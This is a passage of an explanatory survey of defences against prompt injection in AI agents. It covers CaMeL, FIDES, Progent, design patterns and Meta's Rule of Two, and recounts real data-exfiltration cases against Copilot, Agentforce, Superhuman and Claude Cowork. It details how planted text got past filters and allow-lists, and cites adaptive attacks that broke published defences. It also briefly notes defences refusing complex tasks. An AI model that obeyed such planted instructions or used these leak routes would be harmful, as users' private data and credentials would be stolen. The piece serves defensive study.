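Each run of the program reveals the answer to one yes-or-no question. Ten well-chosen questions can identify one price among 1,024, but the attacker would normally have to wait for the owner to run the comparison ten times, so this is a poor way to steal a price list. One answer is enough for some secrets, such as whether a patient has a certain diagnosis.

The third side channel is timing. If a program takes longer when a private number is larger, an attacker can learn something about the number from the delay between two visits to the attacker's server. Narisetty and colleagues say that CaMeL's implementation includes a countermeasure.

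Tallam and Miller suggest several repairs for all three. The interpreter could limit the number of times a loop runs when the count depends on private data, or combine repeated requests into one. It could treat an error as an ordinary result, so that the program continues in the same way whether or not a step fails. It could also deny programs access to a precise clock. Each repair makes a program's visible behaviour depend less on what it has read. But the repairs also waste work, for example by fetching C's offers page every time and ignoring it when the owner did not need it.

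### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

CaMeL's protection depends on a program that is complete before any model reads outside text. Ma and colleagues sort user requests by how much each one leaves to that text. Some requests specify the action and all its details, such as changing an address to one that the user types in. Others specify the action but leave details open, such as paying the bill in a certain file. The most open requests don't specify an action, as when a user asks for everything on a to-do list at a given web address to be done.

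A program can use variables for missing details, though the policies may then require approval. Variables don't help with the to-do list, because the privileged model doesn't know which tools the program should call. The model would have to read the list first, and then anyone who can edit the list could give it instructions.

Many everyday tasks become open-ended halfway through. The owner might ask the assistant to order five kilos from C, and C's checkout page might say that new customers must first open a trade account. This is an instruction in untrusted content, and following it is the only way to complete the order. The privileged model could have written a branch for this requirement in advance, but not for every requirement of every shop.

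Li and colleagues found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to revise its plan partway through. They built AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 tasks that all require such revision and that each include at least one helpful instruction written by a third party. Its tasks are also longer, averaging 7.1 steps instead of 3.5. The usefulness of CaMeL and other defences that rely on an initial plan fell severely on AgentDyn, which suggests that their good scores on AgentDojo partly reflect the kind of task it contains. In their survey, Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about isolation designs and observed that some execution-level defences refuse complex tasks early on.

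Neither of the two attractive ways around this problem works well. The system could stop whenever the page requires something new and ask the owner to approve a revised plan. The owner would then have to judge whether C's demand for a trade account is genuine, often with less information than the model has. Alternatively, the system could pass the page's text to a second agent, which also runs CaMeL, and let it work out the next steps. When Peters-Gill and colleagues tried an arrangement of this kind, the second agent treated the text it received as its user's request, so its privileged model read the planted instruction and wrote it into the program.

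Narisetty and colleagues consider this the deepest open problem in the area, because no one has a principled account of which of these tasks a system can secure at all. An assistant that handles them must either offer a weaker guarantee or rely on a person who pays attention.

### False answers

The CaMeL paper explicitly excludes attacks that only change what the user reads. In the café owner's case, C's page could get the quarantined model to report £9 a kilo instead of £14. The answer is still a number, as the program requires, and the owner is allowed to see it, so the system works as designed and recommends C.

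Debenedetti and colleagues noted this limit in 2024, before CaMeL, when they wrote that isolated models would not help a user who asks for a hotel recommendation if one hotel's listing contains text that makes the model always select it. Planted text can also mislead people other than the user. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe an assistant that sends the day's schedule to the user's boss. A fixed program guarantees that the message goes to the boss and that the assistant does nothing else, but text planted in a calendar entry can still change the whole message.

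Free text is riskier than a number. If the program asks for a summary of C's terms, the reply can contain invented facts about A, or ask the owner to call a particular phone number to confirm the order. Tallam and Miller propose having a model scan every reply for suspicious addresses and commands as a last check. This may catch crude attempts, but it is a detector like the earlier ones, and it would miss a wrong price because the price itself doesn't look suspicious.

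The way the privileged model writes its program affects how far a falsehood can spread. In Willison's version of the comparison, one quarantined model read all five texts and wrote the entire table, so the paragraph on C's website could also have raised A's and B's prices. The CaMeL program makes a separate query for each supplier and builds the table with ordinary code, so C's page can falsify only C's row. The interpreter also tracks the source of each figure and could print "from C's website" next to the £9, so the owner would know which price to check by phone.

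## 2025: labels on data, restricted answers and six design patterns

CaMeL's privileged model has to write a complete program before any model reads outside text. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), published by researchers at Microsoft two months after CaMeL, describes FIDES, a system that uses similar labels but doesn't require such a program. Its privileged model chooses tool calls one at a time, as an ordinary agent does, and can change course after reading trusted data. FIDES hides untrusted data from the model.

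### Two labels and a rule for combining them

FIDES gives every piece of data an integrity label, which records who may have written it, and a confidentiality label, which records who may read it. In the simplest version, the integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted" and the confidentiality label is "public" or "secret". The user's request and the operator's instructions start out trusted and public. Tools label whatever they return, field by field if necessary, so an email's timestamp can be labeled trusted even if its text is not.

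When the system combines two pieces of data, it labels the result with every possible writer of either piece and only the people who may read both. The result is therefore no more trusted and no less private than either source.

Suppose the café owner keeps a contact list that only the owner can edit and only the owner and Dana, the accountant, can read. The owner asks for an email to Dana with C's price and a phone number from the list.

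| Data | Possible writers | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Contact list | owner | owner, Dana |
| C's web page | C, strangers | everyone |
| Draft email | owner, C, strangers | owner, Dana |

The draft's writers are the union of the two lists above it, and its readers are their intersection. The draft is untrusted because its writers include C and strangers.

As in CaMeL, a policy checks the labels before each tool call. A confidentiality policy requires every recipient to be a permitted reader, so the draft may go to Dana but not to C. An integrity policy requires consequential actions to depend only on trusted data. Applied strictly, this policy would also block the email to Dana, because C's page contributed to the text. Costa and colleagues therefore suggest a finer rule for messages: the decision to send and the recipient must come from trusted data, but the text need not. Dana's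 address comes from the contact list, so the email goes out, though an address found in the mailbox would still fail the check.

### Keeping the conversation trusted

The finer rule helps only if C's page was not in the model's input when the model generated the call to send the email. FIDES treats a model's output as influenced by everything in its input, so if C's page entered the conversation, every later tool call would count as untrusted.

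FIDES prevents this by comparing each tool result's label with the conversation's label. If the result would make the conversation less trusted or more private, FIDES stores it as a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model sees all other results in full, whereas Willison's controller hid every result. In a list of emails, the model might see the dates but only variable names in place of the subjects and body text.

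As in Willison's design, the privileged model can pass a variable to a tool without reading it, or query a quarantined model about it and receive the answer as another variable. If the privileged model needs a variable's contents, it can read them with a tool called `inspect`, but the conversation then takes on that variable's label.

The privileged model can reduce the drawbacks of opening an answer by requiring a fixed form, such as yes or no. The software then stops the quarantined model from producing any token that would break the form. FIDES adds the form to the label, so a policy can treat an untrusted yes or no more leniently than untrusted text.

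In one of the paper's examples, the user asks the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The agent fetches the emails, which FIDES hides from it, and asks the quarantined model whether any of them requests a meeting. The agent reads the one-word answer. If it is yes, the agent has the quarantined model extract the details into a variable, then passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading it. A hostile email could invent a meeting or change its date, but it could not make the agent do anything except create an event.

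Like CaMeL, FIDES can still leak information through the choice and order of its tool calls. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee, but it would in effect forbid any call with publicly visible effects after the agent had read something private.

### What FIDES achieved on AgentDojo

The researchers tested FIDES with GPT-4o and an attack that assumes knowledge of the agent's tools. An undefended agent carried out the attacker's goal 152 times. With FIDES's policies switched off, 21 attacks succeeded, because nothing stopped the model from opening hostile variables and acting on them. With the policies on, none succeeded. AgentDojo's scoring recorded three successes, but the researchers rejected them after inspection. That scoring can count a tool call as a success for the attacker even when a policy has blocked it.

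The next table averages the paper's results for the four AgentDojo settings without an attack. "Labels only" is an agent with the same policies but no variables. OpenAI's o1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers.

| Tasks completed | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84% | 84% |
| Labels only | 42% | 44% |
| FIDES | 50% | 61% |

Hiding untrusted data thus recovers some of the usefulness lost to the policies, and using a better model recovers more. GPT-4o sometimes confused variable names or made unnecessary calls that lowered the conversation's trust level. Its 50% here is close to the 53.6% it reached with CaMeL, although the two systems enforced different policies.

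Some of the remaining loss is intentional, because many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the policies forbid. By the researchers' count, the agent has to choose its actions based on what it reads in 44% of banking tasks, 43% of Slack tasks and 5% of office suite tasks. Restricted answers might help with such tasks, but the tested version of FIDES does not include them because most AgentDojo tasks do not need them.

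The perfect security score also depended on good labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it, so the labels were certain to cover every place where an attack could appear. A company labelling its own data has no list of attacks to work from. It has to decide whether to trust customer records when customers typed some of them in. Narisetty and colleagues point out that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it.

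### What a yes or no can carry

In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) built and tested agents that rely on restricted answers. David Wagner's group at Berkeley led the work. The quarantined model may return one or more values, each of which is a whole number, a decimal, yes or no, or a choice from a list the developer wrote in advance. The privileged model reads these values and decides what to do next. Willison's design allowed this only for fixed categories.

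Suppose the café owner wants five kilos from C, provided that C delivers on Mondays. The quarantined model reads C's delivery page, where an attacker has planted a paragraph. If the model may answer in free text, the attacker can make it write "yes" followed by a sentence that looks like the next step of the order, such as "Send C the rival quotes to get a discount." The privileged model reads that sentence and has the tools to act on it. If the quarantined model may answer only yes or no, the attacker can only influence which of the two it gives.

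A yes or no carries one bit of information, and a score from 0 to 10 carries about three and a half. Neither can hold an instruction. A long enough list of numbers can, because each number could stand for a letter, so Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists. Their definition doesn't limit the size of a single number, but a developer can add that limit.

A false "yes" can still do harm. C can falsely claim on its page that it delivers on Mondays, and the owner then has no coffee until Wednesday. The harm depends on what the developer has connected to the answer. If the agent deletes A's email when the answer to "Has A withdrawn its quote?" is "yes", a stranger can destroy the quote with a message that produces one wrong bit. Jacob and colleagues exclude such deception from their guarantee.

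They built three agents, each in an ordinary and a restricted version:

| Agent | Tasks completed, ordinary | Tasks completed, restricted | Attacks successful, ordinary | Attacks successful, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar scheduling | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Software repair | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

In the shopping test, a hostile customer review was meant to steer the agent away from the product it should have bought. The restricted agent never sees the reviews. The quarantined model scores each one on how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. The agent gets the number of reviews and the median of each score, which one hostile review among many barely changes.

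The scheduling agent arranges meetings by email. The ordinary version disclosed private calendar entries in 63% of conversations with a hostile correspondent. The restricted version receives only a list of time slots the other person proposed. The meeting description goes into the calendar as a variable that the privileged model never reads.

In software repair, restricted answers make an agent less effective. The quarantined model has to reduce a bug report written in prose to one of about fifty categories plus the numbers of the suspicious files and lines. A separate model that has not seen the report drafts three repair plans from this, and a quarantined judge that has seen the report returns the number of the best plan. This design took considerable testing to get right, and the agent still fixed a third fewer bugs. *Twin Agent* (2026) argues more generally that any restricted answer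 has to compress everything the quarantined model has read. It also considers plan-first designs less suitable for long tasks such as software engineering, where an agent must keep revising its strategy after seeing results.

### Progent: rules on tool calls

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, take a simpler approach, in which the model may read anything and ordinary code checks each tool call before it runs. Progent has no labels and no quarantined model. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and can set conditions on the call's inputs. Forbidding rules take priority, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. In simplified notation, the rules for the supplier comparison might be:

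```
allow   fetch_page   when address is site_a, site_b or site_c
allow   search_mail
allow   send_email   when recipient is dana
forbid  delete_email
```

The planted paragraph on C's website may still lead the model to write a fetch call with the rival quotes inside the address. That address is not one of the three in the first rule, so Progent blocks the call and returns a message that explains the refusal and restates the owner's request. The rule has to list exact addresses, because if it allowed any address on C's website, C could collect the quotes from its own server's log.

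People can write general rules that apply to every task, such as a ban on deleting a database. A language model writes the rules for each specific task from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent reads any untrusted content.

The rules may have to change as the agent learns more. If the owner doesn't give Dana's address, the first version might allow email to anyone, and a later version only to the address the agent has found. The model that proposes such changes reads tool results, so an attacker can influence it. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, to check whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones refused. If not, they take effect at once; otherwise they need approval. In the researchers' tests, only 6% of changes needed approval.

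The solver compares how much the rules allow but doesn't track where an address came from. If the agent searches the mailbox and finds a stranger's email with a false address for Dana, changing "anyone" to that address narrows the rule, so Progent accepts it. FIDES and CaMeL would catch this through the address's label.

On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o both running the agent and writing the rules, Progent lowered the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. The agent completed about as many tasks as before. An earlier version of the paper reported a fall from 41.2% to 2.2%. For these tests the researchers automatically approved every widening of the rules, to imitate a careless user. When a person with good security awareness reviewed the rules instead, no attack succeeded. With the first set of rules left unchanged, the attack success rate was 2.5%, so most of the protection came from rules written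 before the agent had read anything.

Shi and colleagues also attacked the model that updates the rules, which raised the attack success rate only slightly. An independent retest in 2026 found that the defence held. But Shi and colleagues' figures leave out two of AgentDojo's attacks, which push the agent towards a particular hotel. Progent does not address attacks that stay within the rules or only change what the user reads. In the café owner's case, a permitted email to Dana could contain anything.

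In all of the AgentDojo tests, the researchers also allowed non-sensitive tools that only read data. A developer who copies this setting should still restrict which addresses a web-fetching tool can open.

Progent is easy to add to an existing product because it can run as a separate program between the agent and its tools, with no change to the agent's code. In that setup, it doesn't cover tools built into the agent. CaMeL and FIDES both require rebuilding the agent.

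### Six patterns for narrower assistants

In June 2025, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubted that a general-purpose agent built on current models could offer reliable guarantees. They advised developers to build assistants for particular jobs and described six patterns for doing so. In all six, untrusted content must have no way to trigger a harmful action once a model has read it. The paper applies the patterns to ten imagined products.

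The strictest is the action-selector pattern, in which the model translates a request into one of several actions that the developer has defined and never receives the result. A furniture shop's chatbot, for example, could compare each customer's message with a list of approved requests, run the closest match and send the result straight to the customer. An attacker could word a message so that it matches the wrong entry, but every entry is safe to run. The main drawback is that the chatbot rejects reasonable requests that are missing from the list.

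With plan-then-execute, the model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted content. It may then see the results of those calls and use them to set the details of later ones, but it cannot add a call. This protects little if the tools are flexible. In the paper's example, an assistant that organises files on a computer commits to two commands, one that finds files and one that moves them. Text planted in a file could still make the assistant search for confidential documents and move them to a public network drive.

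The map-reduce pattern suits large collections of similar documents. A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, and the system then combines the answers. A recruiter's assistant could score each CV separately against the same criteria, then rank the candidates. An applicant who hides instructions in a CV can raise their own score but cannot lower anyone else's. The recruiter may still invite an applicant who lied about their experience, as could happen with any dishonest CV.

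The dual-model pattern is Willison's 2023 design, with either restricted answers or hidden variables. The paper applies it to a programming assistant that needs to use code written by strangers. A quarantined model reads the code and its documentation and produces only a formal list of the available functions, with names limited to, for example, 30 characters. The assistant works from that list, without the explanations and examples that programmers rely on. A short instruction might conceivably get through as a function name, though the researchers consider this unlikely if the format is strict enough.

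Code-then-execute extends this to a full program, as in CaMeL. The paper discusses an email assistant that answers a message by looking up the requested information in the user's mailbox. The program determines that the assistant will search the mailbox and reply to the sender. But if the sender is the attacker, hidden text in the message can change what the assistant searches for, and the reply can carry the results in invisible characters. Even a user who reads the draft might not notice. Unlike in the altered-address attack, the reply goes to the recipient the user intended, so a check on the recipient alone would let it through.

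The sixth pattern, context minimisation, deals with hostile text in the user's request, which the other designs mostly treat as trusted. The user may be malicious, or may have pasted in text from a hostile website, as in Samoilenko's attack. The system turns the request into a database query or a similar fixed step, then deletes the request before a model writes the answer. In the paper's medical example, a chatbot summarises a patient's symptoms, gets a diagnosis from a database or a doctor, and explains it to the patient without access to the original message. Planted text could still survive in the summary of symptoms. Deleting the summary as well prevents this but makes the explanation less personal, and the diagnosis still depends on a summary that the patient's message could have distorted.

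Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining patterns. The café owner's comparison could use map-reduce for the three suppliers' prices and a fixed plan for the email to Dana.

### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

The six patterns require a developer to take an application apart. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published at the end of October, offers a quicker test. Until models can reliably recognise and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

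- A: it processes untrusted content,
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data, or
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should act only under supervision, which usually means a person approves its actions. The rule builds on Willison's three conditions for theft but widens the last one to include actions such as deleting mail or placing an order.

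Meta illustrates the rule with an assistant that manages a mailbox and so has all three properties. A developer could remove A by letting the assistant read only mail from trusted senders, or remove B by running it without real private data, for example in a test environment. The developer could also restrict C by letting it send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. For a travel assistant that knows the user's personal details, Meta proposes requiring confirmation of every booking and banning the assistant from opening web addresses it has composed itself.

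An agent may also change its combination partway through a session. It could first browse the web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. It has to lose that ability first because any text an attacker planted on a web page is still in the conversation when the agent reads the private data, and only the lack of an output channel prevents the theft.

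Meta acknowledges that an agent can satisfy the rule and still fail, for instance when a user confirms a warning without reading it. The rule also does not cover misinformation in the agent's answers.

The main criticism concerned a diagram in the original post. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes it as three overlapping circles, with "Danger" where all three met and "Safe" where any two did. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, objected that an agent with properties A and C can do damage without any private data. One of Meta's own examples is a research assistant that reads arbitrary websites and fills in forms on them. Planted text could make it submit spam or abuse through those forms. Willison regretted that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

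One of the rule's authors accepted the objection, and Meta revised the diagram. The author explained that the rule was meant as a minimum for preventing the most severe attacks, and that meeting it does not make an agent secure.

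## 2025 to 2026: output filters based on approved domains, and how they leaked

An assistant that answers questions about a company's email has the first two properties in Meta's rule, because it reads messages from strangers and has access to private data. The rule therefore forbids it to communicate with the outside unsupervised. Microsoft, Salesforce and others still let one model read everything, and tried to prevent such communication by filtering the assistant's output. In 2025 and 2026, security researchers repeatedly got data past such filters. Often the filter worked as intended, and the data left through an approved destination.

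### What the filters check

The simplest filter deletes links and images from a reply before the browser displays it. It searches for the notation that produces them, so it misses any notation its developers forgot. Glean, which makes a search assistant for companies, describes a less drastic filter that keeps a link if a trusted tool returned it, if the user supplied it, or if the customer trusts its domain (the part of a web address that identifies the site). This filter catches many addresses that a model has made up, but it lets through an address on a trusted domain with private data attached.

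An allow-list of domains checks only where a request is going, not what the receiving site does with the data. Either the user's browser or a proxy (a program that an agent's network traffic must pass through) can enforce the list. Microsoft's 2023 fix for Bing Chat used the browser.

Other filters look for the private data itself. Microsoft's consumer version of Copilot could remove sensitive details from a web address before fetching it. Such a scanner has to recognise what is sensitive, and a rival's quote of £880 looks like any other number. PromptArmor, a security company, explains in its advice to Salesforce customers that Salesforce can also mask sensitive values, replacing them with placeholders before the text reaches the model. The model then cannot leak those values, but it cannot compare masked quotes, so masking would not suit the café owner.

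The last option is to ask the user for approval. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved about 93% of permission requests. This alone does not prove carelessness, since most requests are presumably harmless, but Anthropic also found that users paid less attention as they saw more requests. It later confined the agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment that blocks network access by default, and requests fell by 84%.

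Sometimes the attacker fools the user too. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher emailed an Anthropic employee a ready-made prompt, which the employee gave to Claude Code. The prompt mixed routine set-up steps with an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's environment would have stopped the attack, such as blocking the outgoing request or keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach.

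### EchoLeak: an approved address that fetches other addresses

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses a flaw that Aim Labs found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2025. The attacker only had to send an employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve that email along with internal documents, and the planted text then made Copilot put private data into its answer. The flaw became known as "zero-click" because the employee did not have to click anything, although they did have to use Copilot.

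Microsoft had three safeguards, and the attack got past each of them:

1. A classifier looked for planted instructions in incoming text. The attacker worded the email as a request to its human reader, and the classifier missed it.
2. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers. It recognised the usual Markdown form, in which the address directly follows the link's text. Markdown also allows the address to go on a separate line, like a footnote, and the filter missed this form. An image written the same way needed no click.
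3. The browser loaded images only from approved domains. One of them belonged to Microsoft Teams and offered a preview service, which would fetch any address that a request named. The browser asked Teams for an image, and Teams passed the request on to the attacker's server with the private data still in the address.

In the café owner's case, the logo under the table would have a Teams address that contains C's address and the two quotes. The browser checks only the first destination, which is Teams.

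Copilot could leak anything it had retrieved from the employee's mail and files. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim Labs published it in June. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips footnote-style links and embedded images from incoming outside content. They also recommend keeping outside emails separate from internal documents in the model's input.

Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. This is only mildly reassuring, because the victim would have seen at most what looked like a broken image. Anthropic notes a similar problem with agents' logs, where a successful theft looks like any other authorised call.

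Nobody can estimate from such reports how often real attacks occur, because the researchers stage the attacks themselves and rarely say how many attempts failed or which products withstood them. Many also work for companies that sell protection. The reports show only that a particular way of leaking data worked on the day of the test. Rehberger demonstrated leaks from Bing Chat and ChatGPT in 2023, before EchoLeak, although Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind.

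A year later, researchers at the security company Varonis found the relay problem in Copilot again. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes an attack on Copilot's enterprise search that began when an employee clicked a link to Microsoft's own site. The link contained instructions, which Copilot followed as though the employee had typed them. The approved domain this time was Bing, whose image search fetches any image URL it receives.

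Microsoft also had a filter that turned any markup in the answer into harmless text, but it ran only once the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer while the model was still writing it, so the image request went out before the filter ran. The demonstration leaked the title of an email, which can contain a security code. Microsoft patched the flaw. Taler advises vendors to clean the output as the browser displays it, and to review their allow-lists for any domain that fetches addresses supplied by users.

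A service can relay data out of a sandbox without being on an allow-list. Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft agent that works with a user's mail and files, runs code in a sandbox without internet access. But a service outside the sandbox copied files in and out, and it accepted any web address as the location of a file. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* shows how a malicious script could use that service to collect commands from an attacker's server and send back the results. The script came with a "skill", a set of instructions and files that a user adds to prepare an agent for a task. The attacker could read the user's email this way, even after the user pressed the stop button. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 24 June 2026, and Microsoft confirmed on 19 August that the flaw had been mitigated.

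### ForcedLeak: an approved domain that nobody owned

An allow-list can also go out of date. In July 2025 Noma Security found a leak it named ForcedLeak in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents. The attacker needed only a public web form through which potential customers send a company their details. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Noma planted instructions in the form's description field. When an employee later asked Agentforce about the new enquiry, the model also looked up other customers' data and put it into an image address.

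Salesforce's list of approved image sources still included a domain whose registration had lapsed. Noma bought the domain for about $5, and its server received the email addresses of other potential customers, according to Willison.

Salesforce took the domain back and corrected its list. It also began checking the addresses of links and images in its agents' output against a list of trusted ones. Security Affairs' *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection* dates the start of these checks to 8 September, about six weeks after Noma's report. Any other domain on such a list can fail in the same way if its owner forgets to renew it, so a company that keeps one also has to keep checking who owns the domains on it.

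### Approved domains that anyone can use

The email app Superhuman had no faulty entries in its allow-list, as far as PromptArmor's account shows. The list included Google Docs, which is safe to visit, but the same domain hosts Google Forms, where anyone can create a form and read the answers.

PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* (January 2026) describes an attack that required only an email in the user's inbox, which the user did not have to open. When the user asked for a summary of recent mail, instructions in that email made the model output an image whose address was a link to the attacker's Google Form, with the contents of other emails already filled in. Google Forms records a response as soon as such a link is opened, so the browser submitted the emails when it tried to load the image, and the attacker read them in the form's responses. PromptArmor obtained the full text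 of several sensitive emails this way, and parts of more than 40 emails through a single reply from the model.

The browser sent an ordinary GET request. OpenAI limited ChatGPT's 2023 browsing tool to GET requests, but that limit would not protect against a form that accepts answers by GET.

PromptArmor reported the flaw on a Friday night in December 2025. Superhuman disabled the affected features the following Monday and released its first patch the next day. PromptArmor had also found two routes that did not depend on Google Docs. The mail app's web search would open any address, and a related product, Superhuman Go, loaded images from the attacker's own domain. Superhuman released further patches until 11 January. PromptArmor later used the Google Forms route to take emails from an inbox connected to OpenAI's Codex.

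The default allow-list for the browser in Google's programming tool Antigravity included an even less suitable entry, a public service that gives anyone a web address and shows them every request sent to it. In a November 2025 demonstration that Willison recounts, text on a web page made the agent send code and cloud credentials to an address on that service. Google listed such data leaks among the known issues it was working to fix.

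Anthropic made a similar mistake with its own domain. Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) that can reach only a short list of sites. The list includes Anthropic's API, the interface through which programs use its models, because Cowork cannot work without it. But the API also accepts file uploads from any customer. Each customer has a secret key that identifies which account a request belongs to.

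PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published two days after the product's release in January 2026, describes a test in which the user uploaded a Word document found online. The document contained instructions in tiny white letters, along with the attacker's key. Claude Haiku, a smaller model, uploaded a loan estimate with partial social security numbers to the attacker's account without asking the user for approval. Claude Opus 4.5, which is harder to fool, leaked customer records in a second test with a different document. Rehberger had reported this route in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* before Cowork existed, and Anthropic had acknowledged it without fixing it.

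Anthropic's eventual fix checks whose account a request uses. A proxy inside the virtual machine passes a request to the API only if the request carries the temporary code issued for that session, so requests with the attacker's key are rejected. The proxy has to be inside the machine because an upload with the attacker's key looks like any other customer's to Anthropic's servers. Anthropic now calls an allow-list a "capability grant", because approving a domain permits everything an agent can do there.

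Superhuman, Google and Anthropic had all assumed that data sent to a reputable domain would be safe, even though outsiders may be able to read data sent there. If the café owner keeps a price sheet in Google Docs, the assistant needs access to that domain, and C can create a form on it in five minutes. The list would have to name the owner's document instead of the whole site. Anthropic could also check the account, because every request to its API has to identify one. A mail app cannot easily do the same with Google Forms, since a form's address does not show who made it.

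### Reprompt: a check on the first request only

Even a filter that inspects the data itself works only if it runs every time. Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes an attack on Copilot Personal, the consumer version, that needed one click on a link to Microsoft's site. As in SearchLeak, the link contained instructions that Copilot treated as the user's own. Willison's two-model design would have treated them the same way.

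Copilot had a safeguard that removed private details from an address before fetching it, but Varonis found that the safeguard covered only the first request. When the researchers had Copilot twice fetch an address containing a test phrase, the safeguard removed the phrase the first time but not the second. They suspected that Microsoft had limited the check to save time.

Each page that came back could contain another request. The original link requested the user's name, and Varonis's server then requested the user's location and a summary of their last conversation with Copilot. The requests continued after the user closed the tab. Because later instructions came from the server, nobody could tell from the original link what the attacker had taken.

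Microsoft had patched the flaw by late January 2026. Varonis advises vendors to apply safeguards to repeated and follow-up requests too. Varonis said at the time that Copilot's enterprise version was not affected. Five months later, SearchLeak showed that enterprise search also accepted instructions from a link.

### Leaks that happen after the filter

An assistant's filters often apply only in its own window, but its output may then go to another program. People increasingly talk to agents through messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram, which fetch linked pages to show previews. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* points out that this sends the same kind of request as a click. Data in the link's URL therefore leaks as soon as the message arrives, even if the user never clicks.

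The attacker only needs to plant text in something the agent reads. PromptArmor found that the agent OpenClaw was exposed in its default Telegram set-up, and the log of PromptArmor's test site showed a name and a secret access key. OpenClaw's users can turn off Telegram link previews with one line in a settings file. PromptArmor also wants messaging apps to let developers turn off previews for individual chats, because an agent's developer may not control what the app fetches.

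Copilot Cowork had a similar weakness in May 2026, this time in its approval step. Microsoft's documentation said that the agent asked before sending an email or a Teams message, but it did not ask when the recipient was the user. Even a message sent only to the user could leak data, because Outlook and Teams load outside images when the user opens a message, and each image request can carry data.

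In PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, the user adds a skill found online and asks for a recap of the week's work. Five of the skill's 81 lines are hostile. They make the agent create links that let anyone download the user's files without a login, and place those links in the image addresses of a Teams message to the user. When the user opens the message, the attacker receives the links and can download the files. The agent's activity log does not show what the message contained.

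The attack worked in all five trials, but with so few trials, the true success rate could be little more than half. The agent searched more thoroughly for recent documents and leaked more of them with Claude Opus 4.7 than with automatic model selection. The labels in CaMeL or FIDES might not have stopped the message, because the user is allowed to read those files. To prevent the leak, a policy would also have to treat the images in a message as requests to whoever owns their addresses.

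PromptArmor described this as a risk of the product's design rather than a specific bug, and reported no fix from Microsoft. It suggested that administrators block downloads from SharePoint, where companies store shared files. This disables the attacker's download links but also prevents employees from printing the files or opening them in Word and Excel.

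## Late 2025: testing by attackers who know the defence

The researchers who got data out of Copilot, Superhuman and Claude Cowork studied each product's protections and designed an attack to get past them, which is called an adaptive attack. In most academic tests, researchers instead built a defence, ran it against a published collection of attacks, and reported how few succeeded.

### Why a fixed set of attacks flatters a defence

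A fixed test set measures how well a defence resists attacks that its designers could read in advance. A real attacker can study the finished defence and keep rewriting the attack until it works.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared the standard attack in the AgentDojo benchmark with attacks that a program rewrote after each failure. Against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, the standard attack never succeeded, but the rewritten attacks succeeded in 75% of cases. Against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the success rate rose from 30% to 100%, and in half of those cases the program needed no more than 13 tries. A useless filter added to GPT-5 Mini would therefore get a perfect score if it were tested only against the standard attack.

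Companies still publish results of this kind. In June 2026 VentureBeat reported that two of Meta's safeguards together cut attack success on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.75%. One is a version of PromptGuard, a filter that Nasr and colleagues had bypassed in over 90% of cases. Nasr and colleagues did not test it together with the other safeguard, so the pair may do better.

### Twelve defences and four ways of searching

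Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Ten of them protect against prompt injection. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop users from getting forbidden content out of a model.

| Kind | Defences | Method | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Add markers or reminders to the model's input | 95% or more |
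| Training | StruQ, MetaSecAlign, Circuit Breakers | Train the model on examples of attacks | 96 to 100% |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Have a separate model flag hostile text | 90% or more for three, 71% for PIGuard |
| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel, MELON | Run a secret test that planted text should disturb | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case, MELON 95% |

The researchers used several benchmarks, so the figures do not rank the defences against each other.

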